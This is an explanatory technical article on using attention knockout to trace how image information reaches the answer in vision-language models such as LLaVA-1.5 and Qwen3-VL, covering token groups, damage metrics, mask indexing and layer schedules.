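# Tracing image-to-text information transfer in vision-language models with attention knockout

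## How an image reaches the answer in a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and writes text in response. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a street, ask what colour the bus is, and get the answer "red". Attention knockout is a method for finding out where information about the bus travels through the network to produce that answer. A researcher cuts chosen connections inside the model while it processes the image and the question, then measures how much worse the answer gets. If cutting them in the lower layers ruins the answer but cutting them in the upper layers has no effect, the answer depends on those connections early in processing but not later.

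### From pixels to tokens

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (*What's in the Image?*, 2024) describe the prevalent design as having three parts: a vision encoder, an adapter (also called a projector) and a language model. Much of the tracing work relies on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 with a simple version of this design. Its adapter is a small two-layer network that connects the image encoder CLIP-ViT-L-336px to the language model Vicuna (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

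In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. The projector then maps each vector to the size and format of the language model's word vectors. The results are the image tokens, 576 for every image. LLaVA-1.5's successor, LLaVA-NeXT, encodes up to five views of an image separately, which can raise the count to 2,880, as *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) notes.

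The image tokens come before the user's question in the language model's input, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes for LLaVA. A typical input contains, in order, some formatting text, the 576 image tokens, the question tokens, and a few more formatting tokens that open the model's turn. The language model processes image and text tokens in the same way. Each image token also holds information about other patches, because the patches have already exchanged information inside the encoder. For example, the token at the position of the bus may also carry information about the street around it.

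*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the original LLaVA, names the gated cross-attention in Flamingo as another way to connect the two networks. In Flamingo, the image enters through separate layers and is never part of the token sequence, so a researcher would have to cut different connections.

Newer models keep the LLaVA layout but change it in ways that matter for tracing. Qwen3-VL also has an encoder, a small merging network and a language model, but the merger compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch features into a single token, and the number of tokens varies with the image. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes DeepStack, which injects features from several layers of the encoder into several layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that these later injections use the same grid and the same number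 of tokens as the main image input. Because LLaVA-1.5's language model receives all its image information at the first layer, while Qwen3-VL's receives some at later layers, the effects of a cut confined to the lowest layers are not quite comparable between the two models.

### How one position influences another

The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that all have the same structure. Every position in the input has a vector, its hidden state, and each layer updates this vector by adding to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the architecture from this angle and use the common name for the running sum, the residual stream. In the notation of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the update at position *i* and layer ℓ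 is

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where *h* is the hidden state, *a* is what the attention module adds and *f* is what the feed-forward network adds. The feed-forward network computes its term from the state of position *i* alone. Attention is the module that brings in information from elsewhere.

It does so through several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for each position. For a given reader *i*, the head takes the dot product of the reader's query with the key of each position *j* up to and including *i*, scales it, and passes the scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and a further matrix *W*<sub>O</sub> maps the sum back into the residual stream:

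$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\, W_O$$

An attention edge carries information from a source position *j* to a position *i* at a given layer. The causal mask restricts edges to *j* ≤ *i* by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Knockout uses the same method to block edges that the mask leaves open.

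Normalisation and the final step that turns a hidden state into word probabilities also work on one position at a time. Attention is therefore the only way one position can influence another, and attention knockout relies on this. Any image information that affects the answer must cross an attention edge, so if a researcher cuts every edge leading out of the image tokens, at every layer, the model answers without any information from the image.

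The causal mask also lets information flow in only one direction. Because the image comes before the question, question tokens can attend to image tokens, but image tokens cannot attend to the question. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) demonstrates this by varying the prompt order. It compared the hidden states of image tokens at layer 18 with those the same image produces alone, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. With the question before the image, the mean similarity was 0.86, with a low of 0.62. With the question after the image, the mean was 0.91, and the causal mask rules out the question as the cause of the remaining gap. When the question appeared both before and after the image, the image-token states were identical to those from the prompt with the question only before it (similarity 1.000), so the second copy of the question did not affect them.

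When the image comes before the question, as it usually does, the image tokens therefore go through the same states whether the user asks about the bus or about the weather. Any selection of relevant information has to happen at the later positions that attend to them.

### Prefill, generation and the cache

A language model runs in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt, and each attention layer stores the keys and values of every position in the key-value cache. The model then generates one token per step. Each new token's query attends to all the cached keys and values, and the token adds its own key and value to the cache, as the survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes.

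The model predicts the first answer token during prefill, from the top-layer hidden state at the last input position. For a question with a one-word answer, nearly everything of interest therefore happens in a single forward pass, and the result appears at that position. Long answers are more complicated to trace because each generated token can also attend to the cached image tokens. The states of the image and question tokens stay fixed after prefill, as Kaduri and colleagues point out, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to later tokens.

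### Three edges and two routes

When the answer is short, the image tokens, the question tokens and the last position matter most. Three kinds of edge connect them. Arrows point in the direction that information flows, so image→question means that question tokens attend to image tokens.

| Edge | What it can carry | Route |
|---|---|---|
| image→question | image information into the question tokens | text-mediated, first leg |
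| question→last | the wording of the question, and any image information that the question tokens have taken in | text-mediated, second leg |
| image→last | image information straight from the image tokens | direct |

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) defines the two routes this way. It leaves special tokens, such as formatting markers, out of the image and question groups and treats the last position as a separate group. Each entry in the table covers many individual links. With 576 image tokens and a question of ten tokens, image→question has 5,760 links per head in every layer.

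Image information can reach the last position directly or through the question tokens. Cutting image→last blocks only the direct route, while cutting image→question blocks only the route through the question tokens. Cutting question→last blocks that second route too, but it also stops the last position from reading the question, and an answer may fail for that reason alone. For the second route to work, the question tokens must take in the image information at a lower layer than the one at which the last position reads it from them.

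Researchers use attention knockout to test at which layers, and along which of these edges, the answer depends on the image. They have not agreed on the result. As Salazar and colleagues recount, one knockout study of image recognition found that visual information goes directly to the last position, while the study by Zhang and colleagues found that it passes through the question tokens first in all the tasks tested. Part of the difficulty is that a knockout shows what a model can do without an edge, which may differ from what the model does when all its edges are intact.

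### Why attention weights do not answer the question

Looking at the attention weights would take less computation, since every forward pass already produces them, and they seem to show how much each position reads from every other. Kaduri and colleagues began this way. They gave 80 photographs to InternVL2-76B with the instruction "describe the image" and recorded which tokens the generated tokens attended to. The instruction tokens made up less than 5% of the sequence but received over 60% of the attention.

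This could mean that the instruction tokens had stored a summary of the image, which the generated tokens then read. It could also mean that the instruction tokens receive attention for reasons unrelated to the image. The attention weights would look the same in both cases, because a weight measures the share of attention a source receives, not what its hidden state contains by that layer. Kaduri and colleagues then cut the attention edges to test which explanation was right.

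The attention weight alone does not determine how much the source contributes. In the formula above, the weight multiplies a value vector, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) made this point for transformers and proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that LLaVA-1.5-7B directs high attention to a few image tokens that are irrelevant to the text. These tokens are mostly in the background, and their positions stay the same whichever text token attends to them. The researchers named them visual sink tokens, after a similar phenomenon in text-only models, and identified them by extreme values in a few dimensions of the hidden state. They then used a small attention knockout to block the text tokens from attending to the sinks. Performance barely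 changed, but it dropped significantly when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens, so these high-attention tokens were among the least useful.

*VisiPruner* (2025) confirms that visual sink tokens have unusually small value vectors. In one example, when the visual sinks disappeared, about 0.051 of the 0.053 attention weight they had received moved to sink tokens in the text at the start of the prompt. Most of that attention seems to have been surplus that had to go somewhere, since attention weights must sum to one.

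The problem is also statistical. All image tokens come from the same picture, so a token with no influence on the output can receive attention weight because it resembles one that has influence. *CausalPrune* (2026) proves, under an assumed causal graph, that attention weight is a biased estimate of a token's causal effect, meaning the change in the output when the token is masked. The experiment by Kang and colleagues is more convincing because it doesn't need that assumption.

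The debate over whether attention weights explain predictions is older than these models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of importance, and that quite different weights could often yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this does not make attention useless as an explanation, and proposed tests for when it can serve as one. Bastings and Filippova noted in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) that most of this debate concerned small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Its results therefore do not transfer directly to a transformer with dozens of layers. Bastings and Filippova later worked on the study that introduced attention knockout.

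### Where the method came from

That study, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), examined how a text-only language model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The researchers tested GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, and divided each prompt into the subject ("Beats Music") and the relation (all the other words).

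They then blocked attention from the last position to the subject, the relation or itself, over a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They moved this window up the network to find the layers where each block had an effect. Blocking the relation in the earlier layers lowered the probability of the predicted word by 35–45%, and blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. The relation took effect in earlier layers than the subject even when the prompt mentioned the subject first, so the sequence does not simply follow the word order.

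These effects are large partly because the knockout also blocks the first position of the input, which GPT-like models depend on heavily whatever word is there. When Geva and colleagues left that position unblocked, the largest drop for the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, though the peaks stayed in the same place.

This and further interventions suggest that recall happens in three steps. The early feed-forward networks load the last subject token with facts about the subject, the relation reaches the last position, and attention heads in the upper layers then pull the matching fact out of the subject token. In a test of the first step, switching off the early feed-forward networks at that token in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words in its representation by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%. In a test of the last step, at least one attention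 layer wrote the eventual answer to the last position as its top word in 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, but in only 30.2% when the subject was blocked.

Later work suggests that attention knockout generalizes better than its findings, since the layers and mechanisms found in one model family are a poor guide to those in another. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockout on English and non-English prompts and located the transfer of both subject and relation in layers 10–20. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) switched off whole modules instead of edges and found that in models based on Qwen, early attention contributes more at the last subject token than the feed-forward networks do.

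Zhang and colleagues extended attention knockout to images, using models in the LLaVA series. Geva and colleagues had cut only the edges that end at the last position. That is not enough when the input includes an image, because the image information may already have moved into the question tokens before the last position receives any information. Zhang and colleagues therefore also cut the edges from image to question.

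## Choosing questions, token groups and a measure of damage

Before cutting any attention edges, a researcher has to decide which questions to give the model, how to sort the input positions into groups, and how to measure the damage. Each of these decisions can change the conclusion. For example, a cut may more than halve the probability of the right answer without changing the model's answer, so measuring only accuracy would miss the damage.

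### Which questions to keep

Knockout studies often keep only the questions the model answers correctly, because a cut can only remove information the model was using. If the model already calls a red bus blue, we learn little from another wrong answer after the cut. Geva and colleagues applied this filter to text prompts, and Zhang and colleagues to questions about images.

Zhang and colleagues drew their questions from GQA, a dataset that sorts questions about real photographs into 15 types. They chose six types (only a subtype in two cases) on which LLaVA-1.5-13B was more than 80% accurate, and sampled up to 1,000 questions from each that the model had answered correctly. The accuracy cutoff excluded open questions about relations between objects (52.8% accuracy) and about an object's category (62.9%). Their results therefore describe how LLaVA handles types of question it usually gets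 right.

The filter also hides improvements, since accuracy on a filtered set starts at 100% and can only fall. Salazar and colleagues kept wrongly answered questions in their knockout tests. In one test, which asked where an object was in a photograph, cutting image→last raised the accuracy of the small open model InternVL3.5-4B from 27.6% to 41.2%.

Filtering for correct answers also keeps lucky guesses. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 80 of 100 two-option questions from the image and guesses the other 20, getting 10 right. The filter keeps 90 questions, including 10 whose answers didn't depend on the image. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) didn't filter any of their sets by correctness. The safest course is to run the cut on every question and report results for the correctly answered ones separately.

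### Short answers, open or listed

One-token answers are the easiest to trace because the model predicts them during prefill. With a longer answer such as "baseball bat", the model has already written "baseball" when it predicts "bat", so it may be able to predict the second word without the image. Salazar and colleagues therefore score multi-token answers on their first token. Zhang and colleagues measured the first and final piece of each answer and found similar patterns for both.

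First-token scoring works only if no two candidate answers start with the same token and the model's first token belongs to the answer. Zhang and colleagues note that Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B begins its replies with a line break. One remedy is to write the start of the reply for the model, as Salazar and colleagues did with "It is a" for questions about objects in photographs. Capitalization also matters, because most of these models' vocabularies have different tokens for "Red" and "red".

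A question can be open or list its possible answers. Salazar and colleagues tested both formats, ending the prompt either with "Answer with a single word" or with an instruction to choose from a list such as "above, below, left, right". The lists made some questions easier. On photographs, Qwen3-VL-4B located objects with 72.1% accuracy with the options listed and 55.7% without them. A list also puts the correct word into the input, so image information can pass to that word and from there to the last position. In the same study, listing the options changed the route information took when the model recognised objects.

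The scoring differed too. When a question listed the options, Salazar and colleagues took the most probable word in the whole vocabulary as the answer. For open questions, they compared only the valid answers. In one test, each synthetic image showed one shape at the top, bottom, left or right, and the open question asked where it was. Qwen3-VL-4B's most probable word was "center" for 184 of the 400 images, but it still scored 100% because the correct direction always ranked above the other three.

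### How well the model does without the image

A model can answer some questions correctly without the image, so a researcher needs to know its accuracy in that case. If accuracy falls to 40% after a cut and is also 40% with a blank image, the cut has removed everything the image contributed to accuracy.

Accuracy with a black image has to be measured because it can differ from random guessing. Salazar and colleagues measured this baseline separately for each model and dataset. Qwen3-VL-4B reached 36.6% on one set of questions about pairs of objects, where random guessing among four possible answers would give 25%. LLaVA-1.5-7B reached only 0.2% on another set with five possible answers, far below chance. The baseline depends on how often each answer is correct and on which answer the model tends to give without visual evidence.

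The type of blank image can also matter. In a related test on photographs of objects, Salazar and colleagues replaced the image but restored the question tokens' hidden states from a run with the real image. Accuracy was 81.9% with random noise as the replacement and 91.7% with a plain black or white image. A baseline can also come from keeping the real image and cutting every edge leading out of the image tokens at every layer, though this condition never occurs in training.

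### Sorting the input into groups

Every input position should belong to a group, including the positions that the researcher doesn't plan to cut.

| Group | Where to find it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | between the markers that open and close the image, or in one unbroken run in LLaVA-1.5 | the count: 576 in LLaVA-1.5, variable in newer models |
| Question tokens | the user's words | that no role markers have slipped in |
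| Option words and object words | inside the question | that the group includes every piece of a word that the tokenizer splits |
| Template tokens | role markers, image delimiters and other formatting | the tokens between the question and the last position |
| Last position | the final input position | that it is in no other group, although it is usually a formatting token itself |

Splitting the question further can separate effects that would otherwise cancel out. For questions such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", Zhang and colleagues put the correct and incorrect options in separate groups. The probability of the right answer fell when they blocked attention from the last position to the correct option, and rose when they blocked attention to the incorrect one.

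Word order also limits what information a token group can carry. In "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", both options come before "bed", so the causal mask prevents them from receiving information from that word. Zhang and colleagues found that cutting off the correct option mattered much less in questions of this kind, and suggested word order as the reason. Option words are therefore not directly comparable across question types.

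Image tokens can be split by location. The GQA photographs come with bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around each object. Zhang and colleagues used these to separate the patches containing the objects named in the question from all other patches.

Suppose a box spans pixels 100 to 180 horizontally and 60 to 130 vertically in LLaVA-1.5's 336 × 336 input. Each patch is 14 pixels wide and high, so the box touches columns 7 to 12 and rows 4 to 9, counting from zero. That makes 36 object patches and leaves 540 others. The box has to go through the same resizing and cropping as the photograph, or the groups will be misaligned. In LLaVA-NeXT, which encodes several views of the image, the same object can appear in more than one view.

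This split separates locations more cleanly than information, because each image token also holds information about other patches. Earlier work found that patches with unusually large vectors hold information about the whole image, so Zhang and colleagues repeated their test without them. This removed an average of 3.3 patches per image, and the results stayed the same.

### Groups of unequal size

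In the example above, cutting the "other" patches removes 15 times as many edges as cutting the object patches, so it could do more damage simply because the cut is larger. The imbalance between image and text can be even greater. The inputs that Zhang and colleagues gave to LLaVA-1.6-13B averaged 2,021.6 image tokens and 11.3 question tokens.

This affects how to read one of their main results. In LLaVA-1.5-13B's lowest layers, cutting the other patches did most of the damage, while in somewhat higher layers cutting the object patches did. They conclude that the model first takes in information from the whole image and then from the relevant objects. Group size could partly explain the effect in the lowest layers, since the other patches usually outnumber the object patches. It is much less likely to explain the effect in the higher layers, where cutting the smaller group did more damage.

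### The path through an unassigned group

Leaving a group out can leave a path open. Because Salazar and colleagues left template tokens out of their groups, none of their cuts blocked edges into or out of those tokens. When they cut question→last, these paths remained:

- question→template→last
- image→template→last
- image→last

The results suggest that the model used at least one route that bypasses the question tokens. On questions about spatial relations in photographs, cutting image→question at all layers lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 34.9 percentage points, but cutting question→last at all layers lowered it by only 1.5. Salazar and colleagues suggest that image information may have passed through the template tokens, or that the model may have switched to taking it directly from the image tokens.

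The last position needs information from both the question and the image to predict where the cat is relative to the dog. It could not attend to the question tokens, and the causal mask prevents the image tokens, which come before the question, from containing any information about it. Information about the question must therefore have reached the last position through the template tokens that follow the question. Image information could have come the same way or directly from the image tokens, and the test cannot distinguish these routes. Template tokens carried image information in other experiments, so leaving them out is risky.

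Osaka and colleagues avoid this gap by treating the formatting tokens that open the model's turn as their own group and cutting their access to the image in a separate test. A researcher can check for gaps by cutting the edges from the image tokens to every later group at once, at all layers. If accuracy stays well above its level without an image, some path is still open.

### Change in probability

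Zhang and colleagues measure damage by the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

$$\text{relative change} = 100 \cdot \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1}$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities of that answer before and after the cut. If the probability of "red" falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the relative change is 100 × (0.32 − 0.80) / 0.80 = −60%. The model still answers "red" if "blue" rises to 0.25 and the rest of the probability is spread over many words, because no other word is more probable than "red".

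A smaller change can flip an answer. If "red" falls from 0.50 to 0.40 while "blue" rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the relative change for "red" is only −20%, but the model now answers "blue". The change in probability therefore helps find the layers where a cut has any effect, but it doesn't measure how many answers the cut would change.

Averaging this measure can also hide damage, because a relative change cannot go below −100% but has no upper limit. If the probability of the answer to one question rises from 0.20 to 0.60, that change of +200% cancels out two questions whose answer probabilities fall to zero. Plotting the individual questions or reporting the median would reveal this.

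### Change in accuracy

Knockout loss counts answers. Osaka and colleagues define it as

$$\text{knockout loss} = A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{KO}}$$

where *A*<sub>base</sub> is accuracy without the knockout and *A*<sub>KO</sub> is accuracy with it. The difference is in percentage points, and a negative loss means that the cut helped. Salazar and colleagues report the same quantity with the opposite sign, as a change in accuracy.

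The two runs must differ only in the block that the researcher wants to measure. In some tests, Osaka and colleagues block the question tokens' access to the image and then measure the further damage from also blocking the answer tokens' access. The baseline for those tests also blocks the question tokens' access.

The loss in accuracy is zero if a cut spoils 10 answers and corrects 10 others, so it helps to report both numbers. The scoring rule can also increase the loss. Osaka and colleagues count a reply as wrong unless it ends with a line in a fixed format, so a cut that disrupts the format raises the loss even if the model still had the visual information.

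Knockout loss is also hard to compare across datasets, because the image contributes more to some than to others. Dividing by that contribution puts the losses on a common scale:

$$\text{share} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{KO}}}{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{no-image}}}$$

If accuracy is 90% with the image, 30% without it and 60% after the cut, the loss is 30 points out of a possible 60, so the share is 50%. Salazar and colleagues report all three accuracies. The table below gives the shares calculated from their figures for open questions, with cuts at all layers.

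| Model and questions | Cut | With image | Without image | Loss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, object pairs in COCO photographs | image→question | 76.8% | 36.6% | 27.5 points | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, object pairs in Visual Genome photographs | image→question | 79.9% | 19.1% | 27.8 points | 46% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, pairs of synthetic shapes | image→question | 28.5% | 24.8% | 3.7 points | 100% |
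| LLaVA-1.5-7B, spatial relations in VSR photographs | question→last | 35.9% | 10.7% | 28.9 points | 115% |

The top two rows have almost the same loss, but the cut removed about two thirds of the image's contribution on the COCO questions and less than half on the Visual Genome questions.

The share becomes unreliable when the image contributes little. LLaVA-1.5-7B hardly did better with the synthetic shapes than without them, so its 100% is based on about 15 of 400 questions. A share above 100% means accuracy fell below its level without an image. In the last row, the cut also stopped the last position from reading the question tokens directly, which could explain the extra damage.

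### Scoring a description

A free-form description has no single correct answer, so Kaduri and colleagues compare the objects that the model names before and after the cut. A language model lists the objects in both descriptions and matches them. True positives (TP) appear in both descriptions, false positives (FP) only in the description after the cut, and false negatives (FN) only in the original. From these counts come

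$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision falls when the model adds objects, and recall falls when it leaves them out. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

In one example, InternVL2-76B described a photograph of a person in a military uniform. After a cut, the new description still included the person, the sunglasses and the greenery. It omitted the uniform, white cap, smartphone, bottle and building, and added an "outfit" and a black cap. Precision was 3/5, recall was 3/8 and F1 was 0.46.

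The reference is the model's own earlier description, so these scores measure agreement with that description, not accuracy about the photograph. They also ignore everything except objects. In another example, the original description mentioned pigeons, a bagel and a plastic spoon. After the cut, the model described a single pigeon perched on a ledge and defecating. Precision was still 1/1, because only the pigeon counted as an object and the invented event didn't affect the score.

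An F1 of 1 is also an unrealistic reference point, because Kaduri and colleagues found that even cuts with hardly any effect averaged about 0.8. This is mainly because it is often unclear what counts as an object. An F1 of 0.4 is therefore about half the average for an almost harmless cut.

### Control cuts

Any knockout disturbs the model to some extent. A control knockout estimates this disturbance by removing the same number of randomly chosen edges at the same layers. To test 36 object patches, a researcher could cut the edges from 36 random patches in the same image, repeat this with several random sets, and check whether cutting the edges from the object patches does more damage.

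Kang and colleagues included such a control in their visual-sink experiment, comparing the sink tokens with an equal number of random image tokens. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Salazar and colleagues report a control with random edges. The lack of this control matters most when the groups being compared differ in size, as object patches and other patches do.

A matching control is harder to build for the whole image→question group. In LLaVA-1.5, a ten-token question gives this group 5,760 links per head in each layer, while the question tokens have only 55 links to themselves and one another. The formatting text at the start of a typical prompt adds far too few links to make up the difference. A control of equal size would have to include links between image tokens, and cutting those disturbs a different part of the computation. Cutting the same image→question links at other layers is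 a useful alternative because it keeps the group and its size fixed.

### Sample size and uncertainty

In a small sample, a few changed answers can look like a pattern. Salazar and colleagues tested object recognition on 146 photographs and report changes of +1.4, −2.7 and +2.1 percentage points for three cuts, which are net changes of only two, four and three answers. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues report confidence intervals, though Zhang and colleagues used larger samples of 570 to 1,000 questions of each type.

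Osaka and colleagues used between 50 and 300 images per set and calculated 95% intervals with a paired bootstrap. They paired each image's results with and without the knockout. They drew a new sample of images with replacement, calculated the loss, and repeated this 20,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of these losses.

Pairing makes the interval much narrower because both results come from the same images. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 87% to 81%, a loss of 6 points with an interval from 2 to 11. With 100 images, treating the two accuracies as independent samples would give an interval from about −4 to 16, too wide to distinguish the loss from zero. When several questions share an image, as about half of those used by Zhang and colleagues do, resampling should draw whole images so that related questions stay together.

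The bootstrap fails when no answer changes, because every new sample then gives a loss of exactly zero. For this case, Osaka and colleagues give an upper limit on the true rate of change, 1 − 0.025<sup>1/*n*</sup> for *n* independent examples. A knockout that changes none of 50 answers could therefore still have a true rate of change as high as 7.1%, or about one answer in 14. The limit falls to 3.6% with 100 examples and 0.9% with 400.

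These intervals measure only the uncertainty from the choice of images. On one 50-image set, Osaka and colleagues measured a loss of 24 points with one way of batching the computation and 28 points with another, so they always ran the baseline and the knockout with the same settings. Each interval applies to a single point on a curve. If the cut had no effect at any of 40 layers, about two of the 95% intervals would still exclude zero by chance.

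## Blocking attention edges, layer by layer

A researcher can block an attention edge by changing a single number in the attention computation. It is harder to change the right number at the right layers and to confirm that the model's code uses the new value.

### The mask

A head computes the attention weights for all positions at once:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)$$

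The rows of *Q* hold the queries, the rows of *K* hold the keys, and *d* is the width of one head's query vectors. Row *i* of *A* contains reader *i*'s weight for every source. The mask *M* has one row per reader and one column per source. An entry of 0 leaves an edge open, and an entry of −∞ closes it, because the softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and *e*<sup>−∞</sup> is zero.

The causal mask already puts −∞ wherever the source comes after the reader. Attention knockout adds more of these entries: for each edge to block, the researcher sets *M*[reader, source] = −∞ in every head of the chosen layers. Suppose an input has two image tokens, one question token and the last position, in that order. Blocking image→question gives

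$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\infty & -\infty & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & -\infty & -\infty \\ -\infty & -\infty & 0 & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two −∞ entries at the start of the question token's row come from the knockout, and all the others come from the causal mask. The question token can now attend only to itself. The last position can still attend to everything, so image information can still reach it directly.

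Geva and colleagues distinguish knockout, which shows where information moves, from causal tracing, an earlier method that shows where it is located. Causal tracing corrupts the input and then restores individual hidden states to see which ones bring the right answer back.

### What happens to the other weights

Blocking some edges also strengthens the others, because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one. In the example below, the last position gives a total weight of 0.3 to two image tokens before blocking.

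| Source | Weight before | Weight after blocking the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image token 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Image token 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Question token 1 | 0.4 | 0.571 |
| Question token 2 | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| Last position itself | 0.1 | 0.143 |

The remaining weights summed to 0.7 before the knockout, so each is now 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as large. The last position no longer attends to the image, and it also takes in 43% more of everything else. In general, if the blocked sources had total weight *b*, the knockout multiplies the other weights by 1/(1 − *b*). This factor is 1.05 for a head with 5% of its attention on the image and 10 for a head with 90%.

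The effect on the head's output follows from this. Let *v̄*<sub>blocked</sub> be the average value vector of the blocked sources, weighted by attention, and *v̄*<sub>open</sub> the same average for the other sources. Before the knockout, the head's weighted sum is *b* *v̄*<sub>blocked</sub> + (1 − *b*) *v̄*<sub>open</sub>. Afterwards it is *v̄*<sub>open</sub>, so the change is

$$\Delta = b\,(\bar v_{\text{open}} - \bar v_{\text{blocked}})$$

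A knockout therefore has little effect on a head if the blocked sources received little weight or carried much the same content as the rest. If the blocked value vectors are close to zero, as they are for visual sink tokens, the knockout removes almost no information but still changes the output by about *b* *v̄*<sub>open</sub>. Blocking the same number of random tokens doesn't fully control for this, because those tokens may have received much less attention. It helps to report the total attention weight that each knockout removes.

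These exact factors hold only at the lowest blocked layer. Above it, the reader's hidden state has changed, so its queries and scores change too.

A researcher could instead set the blocked weights to zero after the softmax and leave the others unchanged. In the example, the question tokens would keep their weights of 0.4 and 0.2. This avoids the amplification, but the weights then sum to only 0.7, which never happens in normal operation. Researchers usually add −∞ before the softmax, and Osaka and colleagues state that their remaining weights are renormalized.

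### Which index is the reader

Confusing rows with columns in the mask is dangerous because the code still runs. The swapped mask stops image tokens from attending to question tokens, which the causal mask already prevents. The output therefore doesn't change, and the researcher may conclude that the model doesn't need question tokens to attend to image tokens.

The published formulas make this mistake easy. Zhang and colleagues define the causal mask as

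$$M_{s,t} = -\infty \text{ if } t > s$$

so *s* must be the reader and *t* the source. Their knockout formula then adds −∞ wherever *s* is in the source set 𝕊 and *t* is in the target set 𝕋. For image→question, 𝕊 contains the image tokens and 𝕋 the question tokens. Read literally, the formula stops image tokens from attending to later question tokens, which they could never do. The sentence after the formula gives the intended direction: positions in the target set must not attend to positions in the source set. The corrected condition is

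$$M_{s,t} = -\infty \text{ if } t > s \text{ or } (s \in \mathbb{T} \text{ and } t \in \mathbb{S})$$

The large drops in probability that Zhang and colleagues report also rule out the literal version, which could not have changed any probability.

Kaduri and colleagues index their knockout mask correctly. *M*<sub>ko</sub>[*p*, *q*] is −∞ if the attending position *p* is in the target set and the attended position *q* is in the source set. They define this mask separately from the causal mask and then add the two, which makes each easy to inspect.

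Geva and colleagues also list the attending position first, but they define the pair with *r* ≤ *c*, although their causal mask requires *c* ≤ *r*. They also use the opposite names for the two positions, as the table shows.

| Study | Row index | Column index | Name for the reader | Name for the position it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | *r* | *c* | source | target |
| Zhang and colleagues | *s* | *t* | target | source |
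| Kaduri and colleagues | *p* | *q* | target | source |

The phrase "attention from A to B" is just as ambiguous, because A can be either the position that attends or the position attended to. Geva and colleagues use the first meaning when they write of edges from the last position to the subject, while Kaduri and colleagues use the second when they write of attention from image tokens to the text.

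This ambiguity can make it unclear which experiment was run. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) studies how models name objects in photographs and draw boxes around them. Its method section describes blocking attention from all tokens after the image to the object's tokens, but the caption for the results describes blocking attention from image tokens to object tokens. The method section's version still lets image tokens later in the sequence attend to the object's tokens and pass the information on to the text.

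Comparing layer numbers across studies requires the same care. To stop one position from reading another's state at layer ℓ, Geva and colleagues change the mask of layer ℓ + 1, since attention at each layer reads the states that the layer below produced. Zhang and colleagues change the mask of layer ℓ. Osaka and colleagues number layers from 1 in their diagram and from 0 in their formal definition. "Layer 10" in two studies can therefore refer to layers that are one or two apart. This difference matters when blocking a single layer, but hardly matters for a wide window.

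### Which layers to block

Blocking attention at layer 10 stops the reader from receiving information from the source at that layer. It doesn't remove what arrived at layers 0–9, which is already in the reader's residual stream. The choice of layers therefore determines what question the experiment can answer.

Suppose a 40-layer model (layers 0–39) can move the colour of the bus into the question tokens at either layer 5 or layer 12, and either transfer is enough for the right answer. Knockout can then give very different results depending on which layers are blocked.

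| Schedule | Example of blocked layers | Where the colour question fails | What the schedule can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10 | nowhere | a layer that the model cannot do without |
| Centred window of nine | 6–14 | at centres 8 and 9 | a stretch of about nine layers |
| Groups of four | 8–11 | nowhere | a group that the model cannot do without |
| From layer *l* onward | 10–39 | for *l* = 5 and below | the layer by which enough information has crossed |
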